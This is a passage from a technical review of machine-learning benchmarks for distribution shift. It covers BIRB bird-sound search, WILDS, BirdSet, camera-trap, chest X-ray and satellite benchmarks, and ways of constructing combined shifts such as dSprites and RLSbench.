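| EfficientNet, small | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.73 |
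| EfficientNet, large | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.73 |
| Conformer, small | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.77 |
| Conformer, large | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.73 |
| AudioMAE | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.49 |
| YAMNet | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.50 |

Every model did worse on soundscapes. The small Conformer's score for the Hawaiian birds fell from 0.93 to 0.77. Suppose 1,000 of 73,000 windows contain the bird. With a score of 0.93, about 5,000 windows without the bird would rank above a window with it, on average. With a score of 0.77, about 16,500 would.

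The new recorder and surroundings probably cause much of this drop, but the two searches also differ in other ways. The focal set leaves out windows with labelled background birds, which makes it easier. But every window of a focal recording gets the recording's label, even if the window falls in a pause between songs. No model can find a bird in a silent window, so these labels lower the focal scores. Hamer and colleagues ran a separate experiment to isolate label shift.

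The models trained on AudioSet scored close to chance on soundscapes, and no better overall than the averaged spectrograms. Additional training on AudioSet's labels made no consistent difference to AudioMAE. These scores suggest that general audio training alone is a poor basis for this kind of search. The models could still be useful for birds if adapted to bird sounds, which Hamer and colleagues did not do.

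Adding exemplars improved scores, mostly when there were few to begin with. The small Conformer's score on Hawaiian soundscapes rose from 0.66 with one exemplar to 0.76 with eight, but doubling to 16 added only 0.01.

Larger networks generally did not help. With 16 exemplars, the large Conformer scored lower than the small one in every region, and the large EfficientNet beat its smaller version only in Peru. Hamer and colleagues suspect that many species have too few recordings for a large network to learn from. Rauch and colleagues, who used similar soundscapes for ordinary classification, viewed large networks more favourably. In their tests, ConvNeXt, a more complex image network, had a ROC-AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for EfficientNet. Its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.36, compared with 0.32. This is weak evidence for larger networks, because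 the two networks differ in design as well as size, and Google's bird classifier Perch, which is also an EfficientNet, matched ConvNeXt's average precision.

### Are new species the hard part?

The models did not consistently do worse on species they never learned. With 16 exemplars, the small Conformer's soundscape scores were 0.77 and 0.79 in the two regions with only new species, 0.75 on the rare New York species, and 0.76 in the High Sierra Nevada, where every species had training recordings. Its lowest scores were in the regions with both new and familiar species, 0.66 in the Sierra Nevada and 0.61 in Peru. The models did worse on the new species than on the familiar ones in Peru, but better in the Sierra Nevada.

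These comparisons involve different birds in different places, so local conditions could hide the effect of training. For a more direct comparison, Hamer and colleagues also trained a small EfficientNet on all of Xeno-Canto, including the species they had removed or thinned out. To their surprise, it did only marginally better than the version trained on the restricted data, even for Hawai'i, Colombia and Costa Rica. For the New York species, the scores were almost identical.

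The way the search uses the exemplars may be part of the explanation. A trained classifier has a list of weights for each species it knows, which can replace the averaged exemplars as the query. Hamer and colleagues tried this with the rare New York species, and every model did better. Part of the gain may come from more data, since the weights are based on up to 50 windows and the average on at most 16. Still, the result suggests that the network had learned something about these birds that the averaged query did not use. If so, adding a species to the training data would bring little benefit in the standard search, and BIRB's baseline scores would be a poor guide to how hard new species are for a method that uses its exemplars better.

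### Names, labels and missing birds

Combining recordings from different sources requires agreement on what counts as a species. Xeno-Canto used one list of the world's birds, which changes twice a year. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, the main provider of the soundscapes, used another, which changes every August. Each update can rename a species, split it in two or merge it with another. If only one list has split a species, recordings matched by name may contain the song of a different species.

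Hamer and colleagues matched the two lists with a partly automatic procedure and tied the result to the 2021 version of Cornell's list. They dropped four species that they could not match cleanly, including the red-eyed vireo and the green-winged teal. Using a single version keeps the benchmark consistent, but an ecologist who works with a later list would have to convert the model's predictions to that list.

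BIRB also lacks some of the endangered birds that conservationists most want to find. Xeno-Canto restricts access to recordings of species at risk from poaching or harassment, and Hamer and colleagues left these recordings out.

Unlabelled background birds can expose the network to supposedly new species, and they can also spoil a query. One wrong bird in the foreground makes a search with a single exemplar fail, but it has little effect on the average of 16. Some of the improvement from extra exemplars may come from diluting such mistakes. Ghani, Kalkman and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of transfer learning methods and dataset characteristics on generalization*, urge people who label animal sounds to list background species and note when each one calls, which would help with both problems.

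The sets that BIRB compares differ in label quality. The experts' soundscape labels are the most reliable, followed by the volunteers' labels for the main bird. Volunteers' lists of background birds are the least reliable because they are optional and the birds are harder to hear. Hamer and colleagues also searched Xeno-Canto recordings in which the target was only a background bird. For the New York species, this appeared to be the hardest of the three searches, but they could not tell whether the models or the labels made it harder.

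### Setting it up and comparing results

Rauch and colleagues criticize BIRB because users have to process the data themselves and define their own queries, which makes results hard to compare across studies. Users do have to build the test data, which takes 36 to 48 hours and about 256 GiB of disk space, according to the instructions for *Perch*, the Google Research software project that contains BIRB. Rauch and colleagues instead offer BirdSet as a ready-made download with a fixed classification task.

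The second complaint results partly from BIRB's flexibility. Hamer and colleagues published code for their procedure, so a researcher who follows it exactly can compare a new network with theirs. But they invite users to try other ways of combining exemplars and measuring similarity. If two teams use different networks and different queries, readers can't tell which difference led to the higher score.

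In April 2024, the researcher Ilyass Moummad asked on Google Research's page for the project how to run the search task on the test data. That September, Moummad, Serizel and colleagues used BIRB's recordings for a different test in *Domain-Invariant Representation Learning of Bird Sounds* (2024). Their model receives one or five examples of each species in a region and assigns every remaining clip to one of those species. They treat each clip as containing a single species, although soundscape calls often overlap.

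This version is easier to run and score, but it removes part of the shift. The examples now come from the same soundscapes as the clips to be identified, so the model no longer has to match a focal song to a distant call, although the network was still trained on focal recordings. The task also requires labelled examples from the new site, which an ecologist who has just installed a recorder would not have.

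The change of task helps narrow down why BIRB's baselines did worst on Peru. With five examples per species, Perch was right for 71.7% of the clips from Colombia and Costa Rica but only 21.2% of those from Peru. This task had no mismatch between focal exemplars and soundscapes, so such a mismatch can't explain the gap. The larger number of species to choose from in Peru, 132 compared with 89, may contribute. Rauch and colleagues also point to Peru's heavily overlapping calls and to local background noise that is scarce in the training data.

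Like Moummad and colleagues, later researchers have used BIRB's data without its search task. *Universal Incremental Learning for Few-Shot Bird Sound Classification* (Mulimani and Mesaros, 2025) presents the six regions to a model one after another. Each region brings new surroundings and often a mixture of new and familiar species. *Torus embeddings* (2026), which compares geometries for embeddings, uses the test with one or five examples. Google's own *Perch 2.0* (2025) reports results on BirdSet and BEANS, a benchmark of sounds from many kinds of animals. The stated reason is that the two together cover similar shifts and allow a fair comparison with existing models.

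## How do other realistic benchmarks combine shifts?

In BIRB, the test data can combine a new recorder, a different mix of species and species absent from the training data. Most other benchmarks made from naturally varying data leave out at least one of these changes. Their designers usually let the place vary, and the mix of classes varies with it, but they exclude classes that are missing from the training data. Some also even out the class proportions at test, which removes much of the label shift that a new place would bring. It helps to compare the designs by what changes between training and test, what the designers hold fixed and whether any test class is new.

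### Data as a mixture of domains

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets, with tasks that range from finding tumours in tissue slides to completing computer code. Koh and colleagues describe all ten with one model. Each domain d, such as a camera or a hospital, has its own fixed distribution P_d of inputs and classes, and the training and test data are different mixtures of these:

P_train = Σ_d q_d(train) P_d

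P_test = Σ_d q_d(test) P_d

The weight q_d is the share of the data that comes from domain d. It is unrelated to the q in the first section, which stood for the data in use.

In domain generalization, the training and test data share no domains, and the usual score is the average over the test data. In subpopulation shift, the test domains are all familiar from training and only their proportions change, so the usual score is the result in the worst domain. A hybrid task combines both shifts. For example, its test data might come from new years but from familiar regions in new proportions.

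Even if only the weights change, both the mix of classes and the look of each class can change. In a made-up example, 80% of the photos from a woodland camera show deer and 20% show foxes, while a grassland camera has the opposite proportions.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the woodland camera | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight of the grassland camera | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of deer among all photos | 74% | 26% |
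| Share of woodland scenes among deer photos | 97% | 31% |

The 97% is the woodland camera's deer photos divided by all deer photos: 0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Almost all the deer in this training mixture therefore appear among trees. At test, both p(y) and p(x|y) differ from training, although nothing has changed at either camera. Strict label shift would hold only if deer photos looked alike at the two sites.

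The model also assumes that each domain stays the same. A camera whose surroundings change from spring to winter fits the model only if each season counts as a separate domain.

A benchmark can use real domains and still keep the class balance constant. Camelyon17, the tumour task in WILDS, has tissue images from five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues train on three hospitals, tune the model on a fourth and test on the fifth. Half the images in each set contain tumour, so the class balance stays the same when the hospitals change. Accuracy was 93.2% on images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. The size of that drop depends partly on the choice of test hospital. Koh and colleagues picked the one whose images looked most distinctive. Accuracy at the fourth hospital was 84.9%, although that figure is too favourable because they had tuned the model there.

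### New cameras, familiar species

The class balance varies in iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS. It has 203,029 photos from 323 motion-triggered cameras in several countries, sorted into 182 classes. About a third of the photos are in the "empty" class. The number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to choosing settings and 48 to testing. Sites differ in light, vegetation, camera angle and animals, so a model can learn to associate one clearing with peccaries, which doesn't help at a new site. The main score is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photos that the model identifies with the share of the model's guesses of that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. A standard model scored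 47.0 on new days at the training cameras and 31.0 at the new cameras.

Assigning cameras to the training and test sets at random limits the label shift. Species mixes differ greatly from one camera to the next, but the pooled training and test cameras differ mainly by chance. A conservation group that took the model to a new country would face a larger change. The type of device also stays the same, whereas BIRB moves from a pointed microphone to an unattended one.

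Koh and colleagues also deleted test photos of any class that was absent from training. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since a model with a fixed list of classes has to get such photos wrong. But it also means the benchmark doesn't test how models handle new classes, which ecologists are likely to encounter whenever they install cameras somewhere new.

### New years and uneven regions

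FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is one of the hybrid tasks. A model classifies satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping malls or road bridges. The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013, and the test set has 22,108 from 2016 onwards, at different locations. Both periods include all five world regions, but Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the others. The main score is accuracy in the region where the model performs worst.

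A standard model produced these accuracies at locations it had not trained on:

| Region | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

On the earlier images, the model did better in Africa than in most other regions, so testing regions alone would not have shown a problem there. Testing time alone would have shown average accuracy falling from 59.7% to 53.0%. The model's failure on two out of three recent African images shows up only when region and time are tested together.

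It is unclear why accuracy fell in Africa. A shortage of training images can't fully explain it, because Oceania also has few and the model does much better there. Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift contributes, since the African images show many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities than those from elsewhere. But the model did well on earlier African images, so a constant difference in class mix can't explain the fall. They suspect that Africa changed more over the period than other regions did. The WorldView-3 satellite sensor, which came into service in 2014, could also be a cause, but accuracy declined gradually and didn't drop sharply when the sensor appeared. The newer images are not simply harder to classify, since a comparison model trained partly on newer images did much better in its worst region.

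Combining shifts does not always widen the gap in a model's performance between groups. In PovertyMap, where a model estimates household wealth in 23 African countries from satellite images, testing on new countries widened the performance gap between urban and rural areas. But in a task on Amazon product reviews, the gap between well-served and badly served reviewers was about the same whether or not the model had trained on their earlier reviews.

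PovertyMap may also include a change in p(y|x), which correcting for new proportions would not fix. A metal roof can indicate a wealthier household in Kenya and Uganda, but Koh and colleagues note that it may indicate a poorer one elsewhere.

### Does WILDS overstate the harm?

Koh and colleagues chose their datasets by three criteria:

1. The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models.
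2. The score and the split between training and test data had to reflect a real use, which they worked out with experts in each field.
3. Models had to have some way of learning to cope, such as training data from several domains with a record of which example came from which. Koh and colleagues call this potential leverage.

If designers keep only the shifts that cause a large drop in performance, the average drop in their benchmark is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary change of place or time. All ten WILDS datasets show a substantial drop, so a reader could wrongly conclude that new data nearly always cause one.

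Koh and colleagues also describe shifts that they studied but left out of their benchmark. In Amazon and Yelp reviews, many changes of user, product category or time caused only modest drops in performance. Moving to new locations was also harmless for object recognition in driving footage. In records of police stops in New York, models predicted whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon much less accurately for some racial groups and places. Training specifically on those groups and places did not narrow the gaps, so distribution shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues think the data for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

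They excluded another dataset even though performance did fall. The task was to predict where proteins bind to DNA in new cell types. They could not train a model that worked for all the cell types even when it had examples of each, so a drop on new ones would have been hard to interpret.

This list shows that harmless shifts exist, but not how common they are, because the datasets that Koh and colleagues considered are not a random sample of real uses. This limitation matters less for comparing methods, since a dataset with no drop in performance would be little help in finding out which method reduces one.

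Selecting shifts because they lower performance could also hide harm. If the designers had checked FMoW for regional differences using only the earlier images, they would have had no reason to keep the regions in the task. The leverage requirement also excludes some difficult cases. When a hospital abruptly changes how it performs a procedure, the older data may contain nothing from which a model could learn to adjust.

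### BirdSet keeps the recorder and drops the new species

BirdSet shares six test regions with BIRB and adds a seventh set of soundscapes, from France and Spain. Its task is ordinary classification, in which a model has to name every species in each five-second segment of a soundscape. The training data come from Xeno-Canto, so models still have to generalize from focal recordings to soundscapes. The number of labels also changes, because a training recording usually has a label for one bird, while a test segment may contain several birds or none. Rauch and colleagues reduce this difference by mixing training clips together and adding background noise.

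Researchers can train in three ways:

| Regime | Training recordings | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 528,434 | 9,734, from around the world |
| Medium | 89,798 | The 409 that occur in the test data |
| Dedicated, with a separate model for each region | From 3,626 for Hawai'i to 28,403 for New York State | Only those in that region's test set |

From one regime to the next, the list of training species gets closer to the list of test species, but the amount of training data also shrinks, so comparing the regimes doesn't isolate the effect of label shift. For ConvNeXt, the average ROC-AUC was 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83 in the three regimes. The small differences could mean that neither change matters much, or that a more relevant list of species makes up for having less data.

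Rauch and colleagues also discard the model's predictions for species that are absent from the test set. In Peru, a model trained on 9,734 species keeps only 132 of its outputs, so it can't confuse a Peruvian bird with one from another continent. In effect, the model has a perfect list of the local species, whereas an ecologist at a new site would have at best an approximate one. Discarding outputs removes part of the label shift, although the proportions of the remaining species still differ from those in the archive. It helps when the model has to pick the most likely species in a segment, but it hardly affects ROC-AUC, which evaluates the ranking of segments separately for each species.

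BirdSet also has no new species at test time, because its training data includes recordings of all the test species, even the Hawaiian ones that BIRB removed from training. It therefore can't show how well a model finds species it wasn't trained on, but it is a more realistic test than BIRB for birds that volunteers have already recorded.

### One camera over many months

iWildCam tests whether a model works at a new camera. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, argue that ecologists care more about whether it keeps working at the same one. Their benchmark, StreamTrap, follows 546 fixed cameras from 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 photos spread over at least six months. They divide each camera's photos into 30-day intervals and merge those with fewer than 200 photos. A model may train on all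 labelled photos up to interval j, and its test is interval j + 1.

The camera and the site stay the same, while the vegetation, weather and animals change. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in the animals by comparing each species' share of the photos in consecutive intervals. If p_j(c) is the share of species c in interval j and there are n intervals, then

TCDS = [1 / (n − 1)] Σⱼ Σ_c | p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c) |

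Temporal class distribution shift (TCDS) is 0 if the species mix never changes and 2 if consecutive intervals never share a species. Half the score is the average share of photos that would have to show a different species to turn one interval's mix into the next. Jeon and colleagues illustrate it with two cameras that score 0.12 and 0.77, or about 6% and 39% of the photos.

The test sets do not fully reproduce these changes, because Jeon and colleagues balance the species within each one. If foxes go from 10% of the photos to 60%, they still count only as much as any other species in the test. Jeon and colleagues also set aside species with fewer than ten photos in an interval and analyse them separately. The remaining label shift comes mostly from species that appear or disappear, and from training on unbalanced data but testing on balanced data.

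A species that first appears at a camera during a test interval is new to the model only in a limited sense. Every model starts from BioCLIP 2, a network trained on biological images and text that can recognize more than 800,000 species. In the main experiments, each model also receives a list of the species to expect at each camera.

Without any training on a site's own photos, BioCLIP 2 was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras but only 50% to 80% accurate at another 162. Jeon and colleagues then compared ways of adapting it at 20 cameras:

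| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without adaptation | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training on all past photos | 53.2% |
| Improved training on all past photos | 82.2% |
| Improved training on photos from every interval, including later ones | 90.4% |

The improved method adjusts only a small part of the network and corrects for class imbalance. It beat the unadapted BioCLIP 2 model at 15 of the 20 cameras, with the largest gains where that model had performed worst.

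Jeon and colleagues attribute the gap between 82.2% and 90.4% mainly to changes between intervals. Some of the gap probably arises because the model with access to every interval also learns from more photos. Imbalance is a serious problem even without a change over time. At a typical camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the photos. Even with photos from every interval, ordinary training produced a worse model than the unadapted one at 214 of the 546 cameras.

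A move to a new place can also change how finely a model has to distinguish animals. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adapted DeepFaune, a European camera-trap classifier, to 28 British classes. DeepFaune labels every squirrel "squirrel", but British conservationists need to tell the protected red squirrel from the invasive grey. On 20,212 photos from a citizen-science project, the adapted model was 88.8% accurate with the British labels, and the latest version of DeepFaune was 56.5% accurate. When Fergus scored both with DeepFaune's coarser labels, DeepFaune was 91.4% accurate and the adapted model 88.8%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the adapted model's apparent advantage came from the list of classes, and a benchmark that ignored the mismatch could have made it look like better recognition.

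### X-rays and satellites

Hospitals differ in their machines, patients and mix of diseases, so medical images could support a test as broad as BIRB. The closest recent attempt is the 2026 edition of CXR-LT, a competition on chest X-rays. According to *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organizers combined images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with images from the US National Institutes of Health to evaluate models across centres. A few findings in these images are common and many are rare.

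*Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes one task covering 30 findings that occur in the training labels and another covering six that do not. Models receive no labelled examples of these six, which is stricter than BIRB, where they receive a handful of exemplars.

The source of the labels changes too. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) explains that the training labels come from written radiology reports, while radiologists labelled the test images directly. If a doctor saw a minor finding but left it out of the report, the image would count as negative in training, but a similar test image could count as positive. Bird benchmarks have a comparable gap between volunteers' labels and experts' annotations.

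It is less clear whether the hospital and the machine also change between training and test. The competing team describes a dataset built from PadChest alone. Even with two sources, the test set includes a new hospital only if the organizers keep one source out of training. If the training and test sets both contain images from both sources, the equipment varies, but none of it is new in the test set.

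Recent satellite benchmarks tend to test the changes separately. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) mainly tests changes of sensor. Models are trained on one set of wavelength bands and tested on others, including one test that moves from optical images to radar. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) covers more changes, including new camera angles, resolutions, dates and types of sensor. It also introduces new classes with five labelled examples each, but tests them in a separate task from the change of sensor. A model could do well on both tasks and still fail to recognize a newly learned class in images from another sensor.

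FMoW is therefore still the better satellite example of instrument, place and class balance changing together, despite its age. The table compares the main designs with BIRB.

| Benchmark | What changes | What the designers fix or remove | New classes at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRB | Recorder, surroundings, species mix | Training recordings of chosen species | Yes, in four of the six test regions, with 1 to 16 exemplars |
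| Camelyon17 | Hospital, staining, patients | Equal shares of tumour and normal tissue | No |
| iWildCam | Site, background, species mix | Type of device; photos of species absent from training | No |
| FMoW | Year, exact location, sensors, class mix | The five regions and 62 categories | No |
| BirdSet | Recorder, surroundings, species mix | Predictions for species absent from the test set | No |
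| StreamTrap | Season, background, species present | Camera and site; equal shares of species at test | Only compared with earlier photos from the same camera |
| CXR-LT 2026 | Source of labels, possibly hospital and machine | Separate tasks for known and new findings | Yes, six findings with no labelled examples |
| OpenEarthSensing | Sensor, angle, resolution or date | Separate tasks for new conditions and new classes | Yes, with five examples each |

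## Can combined shifts be constructed from labelled data?

FMoW is limited to the combinations of year, region and class mix in its satellite archive. Corrupting images with software allows any combination of shifts, but the results resemble few real conditions. A compromise is to start with images that have several labels each, or with datasets that already differ, and choose which examples go into the training and test sets. The benchmark designer can then add, remove or combine shifts without editing any images.

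### One shift for each attribute

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, used datasets that list several attributes for every image. (They are a different team from the one that built StreamTrap.) One of these datasets is dSprites, a collection of simple drawings. The class is the shape, which is a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each drawing also has one of three object colours, one of three background colours and one of three sizes, which makes 81 combinations. The test set contains all 81 in equal numbers. The training set differs from it in one or more of these ways:

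- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with the class in training but not at test. For example, nearly all training squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue. About 1% of the training images break the pattern.
- **Low data drift:** some values of an attribute are rare in training but as common as the others at test. For example, few training shapes are red.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values are missing from training. For example, no training shape is blue.

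To create two shifts at once, the designer assigns them to two different attributes. This table combines a spurious correlation with an unseen data shift:

| Attribute | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | Red squares, yellow ellipses, blue hearts, with about 1% exceptions | Every colour equally often for every shape |
| Background | Orange or green | Orange, green or purple |
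| Size | All three sizes equally often | All three sizes equally often |

A red heart on a purple background then presents both problems, because its colour suggests a square and the model has never trained on a purple background.

If a stands for all the attributes other than the class, the distribution of the data is

p(x, y, a) = p(y, a) p(x|y, a)

The designer changes only p(y, a), which is how often each combination of shape and colour occurs. The images within each combination come from the same collection, so p(x|y, a) stays fixed. But p(x|y) changes, because squares are typically red in training but not at test. The proportions of the three shapes can stay the same, so the resulting shift need not include label shift.

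With three attributes, there are nine ways to impose a single shift, 18 to impose two different shifts and six to impose all three, for a total of 33 cases per dataset. Jeon and colleagues built these cases from dSprites and four other datasets, which contain computer-generated solids, photographs of toys, celebrity faces and clothing. They added iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 for comparison, which brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test sets. They tested 26 methods and trained more than 100,000 models.

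### A correlation outweighs the other shifts

Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts rose. Low data drift and unseen data shift lowered accuracy more together than separately. But a spurious correlation alone lowered it more than those two combined, and adding either of them to the spurious correlation barely lowered accuracy further.

Jeon and colleagues based this comparison mainly on dSprites and the faces, because only these had enough images to keep the training sets about the same size. For the computer-generated solids, the training set had 624 images under low data drift but only 49 under a correlation plus an unseen data shift. Comparing results on the solids would not separate the effect of the shifts from the effect of having too little data.

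The small drop in accuracy from adding a shift to a correlation may be partly a floor effect. A model that used only colour would get a third of the dSprites test images right, which is no better than guessing, so an unfamiliar background could hardly make it worse. The models probably relied only partly on colour, but the more they relied on it, the less accuracy they had left to lose. The result therefore doesn't show that new backgrounds are harmless, and other shifts might lower accuracy more if the correlation had more exceptions.

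The strength of a correlation can also change by accident when a designer changes something else. In one experiment with Stylized Meta-Album, Mussard and colleagues pick K classes and K visual styles and pair each class with one style. They keep all the training images of these pairs but only a fraction μ of the images for every other combination. They also discard up to 70% of the images of each class at random, so the class proportions differ between the training set and the balanced test set. If all combinations start with equal numbers of images, the share of a class's training images in its main style is

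1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ)

With μ = 0.05, this share is 95% for two classes and two styles but only 65% for twelve of each. Mussard and colleagues report that having more combinations reduced bias and changed which methods did best. Some of that effect may come from the weaker correlation.

It also matters which attribute the designer correlates with the class. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, studied this with six models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one test, they trained each model on demonstrations that always paired the same colour and object, such as blue stars and red cups. They then told the robot to "grasp the blue cup" with only a blue star and a red cup present. Neither object fits the instruction, so the robot's choice shows which word had more influence.

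For two attributes, the measure is (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂), where N₁ and N₂ count the attempts that follow each attribute. The model π0.5 scored 57.3% for colour against object, meaning it followed colour in about 79% of the attempts that followed either one. Colour ranked first or joint first for all six models, and size ranked last for five. A benchmark that correlates the class with colour may therefore be much harder than one that correlates it with size, and an average over attributes would hide the difference.

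### Models that skip the skewed training set

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven models that accept both images and text, including CLIP and GPT-4o. They had the models choose from a list of class names without training them on the constructed datasets. Average accuracy was 82% on the five constructed datasets and 32% on iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17.

These figures are weak evidence about how robust the models are to the imposed shifts. A correlation in the training set can't affect a model that never trains on that set, and each model has the same score whichever shifts the designer imposes. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since naming one of three shapes is much easier than naming one of 182 kinds of animal, with or without a shift.

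Further training raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam and from 51.1% to 95.3% on Camelyon17, both natural datasets. The low starting scores therefore came largely from unfamiliarity with the tasks. Training helped InstructBLIP less, and it reached only 12.1% on iWildCam. LLaVA-1.5 scored between 49% and 86% on dSprites depending on how the researchers phrased the question. All seven models date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

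### What selection from labelled images leaves out

A test set with equal numbers of every combination makes analysis easier, but few real settings have such an even mix. A method could do well on average on this test set and still do badly on the combinations that are most common at a particular site.

These benchmarks also use few attributes. For the faces, Jeon and colleagues used only hair colour, hair style and smiling, because other attributes left too few images for some combinations. The clothing test set has just 80 images, so one image changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Each type of shift applies to only one attribute at a time, so the benchmarks do not test cases such as a new background together with a new object colour. Every test class also occurs in training, so they cannot test the search for species absent from training, as BIRB does.

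Jeon and colleagues tried two ways around the need for labels. The first added noise, snow or a distortion to some of the faces and treated each corruption as an extra attribute, which brings back the artificial changes the approach was meant to avoid. The second sorted the faces into six groups by their embeddings, then trained on some groups and tested on others. This works with unlabelled images, but the groups have no names, so the designer can't easily tell which property changed.

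The adaptation tests by Mussard and colleagues come closer to BIRB's combination of shifts, because the style changes and the classes can differ too, but they used software to produce the change of style.

### Adding a class shift to a natural one

Garg and colleagues start from shifts that mostly already exist. Their benchmark, RLSbench, draws on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. In one shift, a model trains on ImageNet and is tested on photographs that other researchers later collected by the same procedure. Other shifts change the hospital, the US state or the style of picture, for example from product photographs to clip art, and some use artificial corruptions.

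The class proportions change little or not at all in these pairs, so Garg and colleagues create class shifts by resampling the test data with the random draws described earlier. They use the original proportions and four levels of severity, with two draws for each, which turns the 56 original pairs into 560 (56 × 5 × 2). Because the same change of hospital or style occurs with mild and severe class shifts, researchers can measure how a method's performance changes as the class shift grows.

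They compared 13 methods that adapt a model using unlabelled test data with a model trained only on the labelled training data. Many of the methods helped when the class proportions stayed the same. On images, under the most severe shift in class proportions tested (α = 0.5), the methods often did worse than no adaptation, except for Noisy Student, which trains a new model on an earlier model's predictions.

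Domain alignment, which trains a network to give the training and test data similar embeddings, fails when class balance changes. Suppose sparrows make up 50% of the training clips and 90% of the test clips. If the two sets of embeddings match exactly, a classifier that is accurate in training will label about half the test clips as sparrows, so roughly 40% or more of its test labels must be wrong. Other methods recalculate a network's internal averages from the test data. When one class dominates, those averages probably reflect that class as much as the new setting.

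Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. Resample the training data so that all classes are equally common.
2. Use the current model to guess the classes of the unlabelled test data, and resample those data to make the guessed classes equally common too. Repeat this in every round of training.
3. After training, estimate the true class proportions of the test data and adjust the predictions to match.

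Step 3 uses the correction from the first section. The old proportions cancel because the model trained on equally common classes.

The corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large class shifts, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions stayed the same. Ordinary adaptation methods with these corrections also beat three methods designed for this combination of shifts. Those three often did worse than no adaptation when the class shift was severe. The adjustment in step 3 could slightly hurt some methods when the class shift was mild, because it replaced proportions that were already about right with an imperfect estimate.

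No method was best for every kind of data. FixMatch, which trains a model on its own confident predictions, did best overall on images when combined with both corrections. The unadapted model with only the final adjustment did best on text, and a domain alignment method with both corrections did best on tables.

Estimating the class proportions only partly fixed the problem. The estimation methods assume strict label shift, in which the proportions change but the inputs within each class do not. A new hospital or picture style violates this assumption. Garg and colleagues found that how well the estimates worked depended on how the inputs changed, and that knowing the true proportions would have improved accuracy further.

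Drawing class proportions at random also removes the connection between changes that tend to occur together. A hospital that treats the most serious cases may have both different scanners and more disease, but in RLSbench the class mix is unrelated to the change of hospital.

### Mixed shifts and compounded shifts

A test set can contain several shifts without any example showing more than one of them. The shifts are mixed if half the test images are foggy and the other half are noisy, and compounded if every image is both.

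For a model that doesn't change during the test, accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of its accuracy on each part. If it gets 60% of foggy images and 50% of noisy images right, it will get 55% of an even mixture right. These numbers don't determine its accuracy on images with both fog and noise, which could be anywhere from slightly lower to very low.

*MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces potpourri, a benchmark that combines collections of corrupted ImageNet photographs, artistic renditions, sketches and photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. Each image comes from only one of these collections. A second version adds ordinary ImageNet photographs to check whether a model still recognizes familiar images.

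Mixing shifts matters here because the test is for methods that update a model as unlabelled images arrive. Fan and colleagues cite a strong earlier method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% with one kind of shift at a time to 65.9% with mixed shifts. They measured the updates that 15 corruptions would each produce and found an average cosine similarity of 0.69, so an update that suits one corruption may not suit another. Their own method, which sends different images to different sets of parameters, reached 65.1% on potpourri, compared with 63.0% for the earlier method and 54.2% for the same network without updates. These experiments test learning from a varied stream of images, but they don't test recognition of an image with several problems at once.

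The constructed dSprites test lies between the two. In the example with misleading colours and a new background, two-thirds of the test images have a colour that conflicts with the training pattern and one-third have a purple background. Only two-ninths have both and two-ninths have neither, so the average accuracy could hide a severe drop on the images with both.

Label shift can't combine with another shift within a single image, because class proportions are a property of a whole dataset. In RLSbench, every test image may come from a new hospital, but the change in class proportions exists only across the test set.

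### Do the harms add up?

Robotics researchers have tested compounded shifts more directly, by changing two features of a scene at once. Let s₀ be a robot's success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ its rates with each change alone, and s₁₂ its rate with both. Three simple predictions for s₁₂ are:

- **Only the worse change matters:** the smaller of s₁ and s₂
- **The harms multiply:** s₁ s₂ / s₀
- **The harms add:** s₁ + s₂ − s₀

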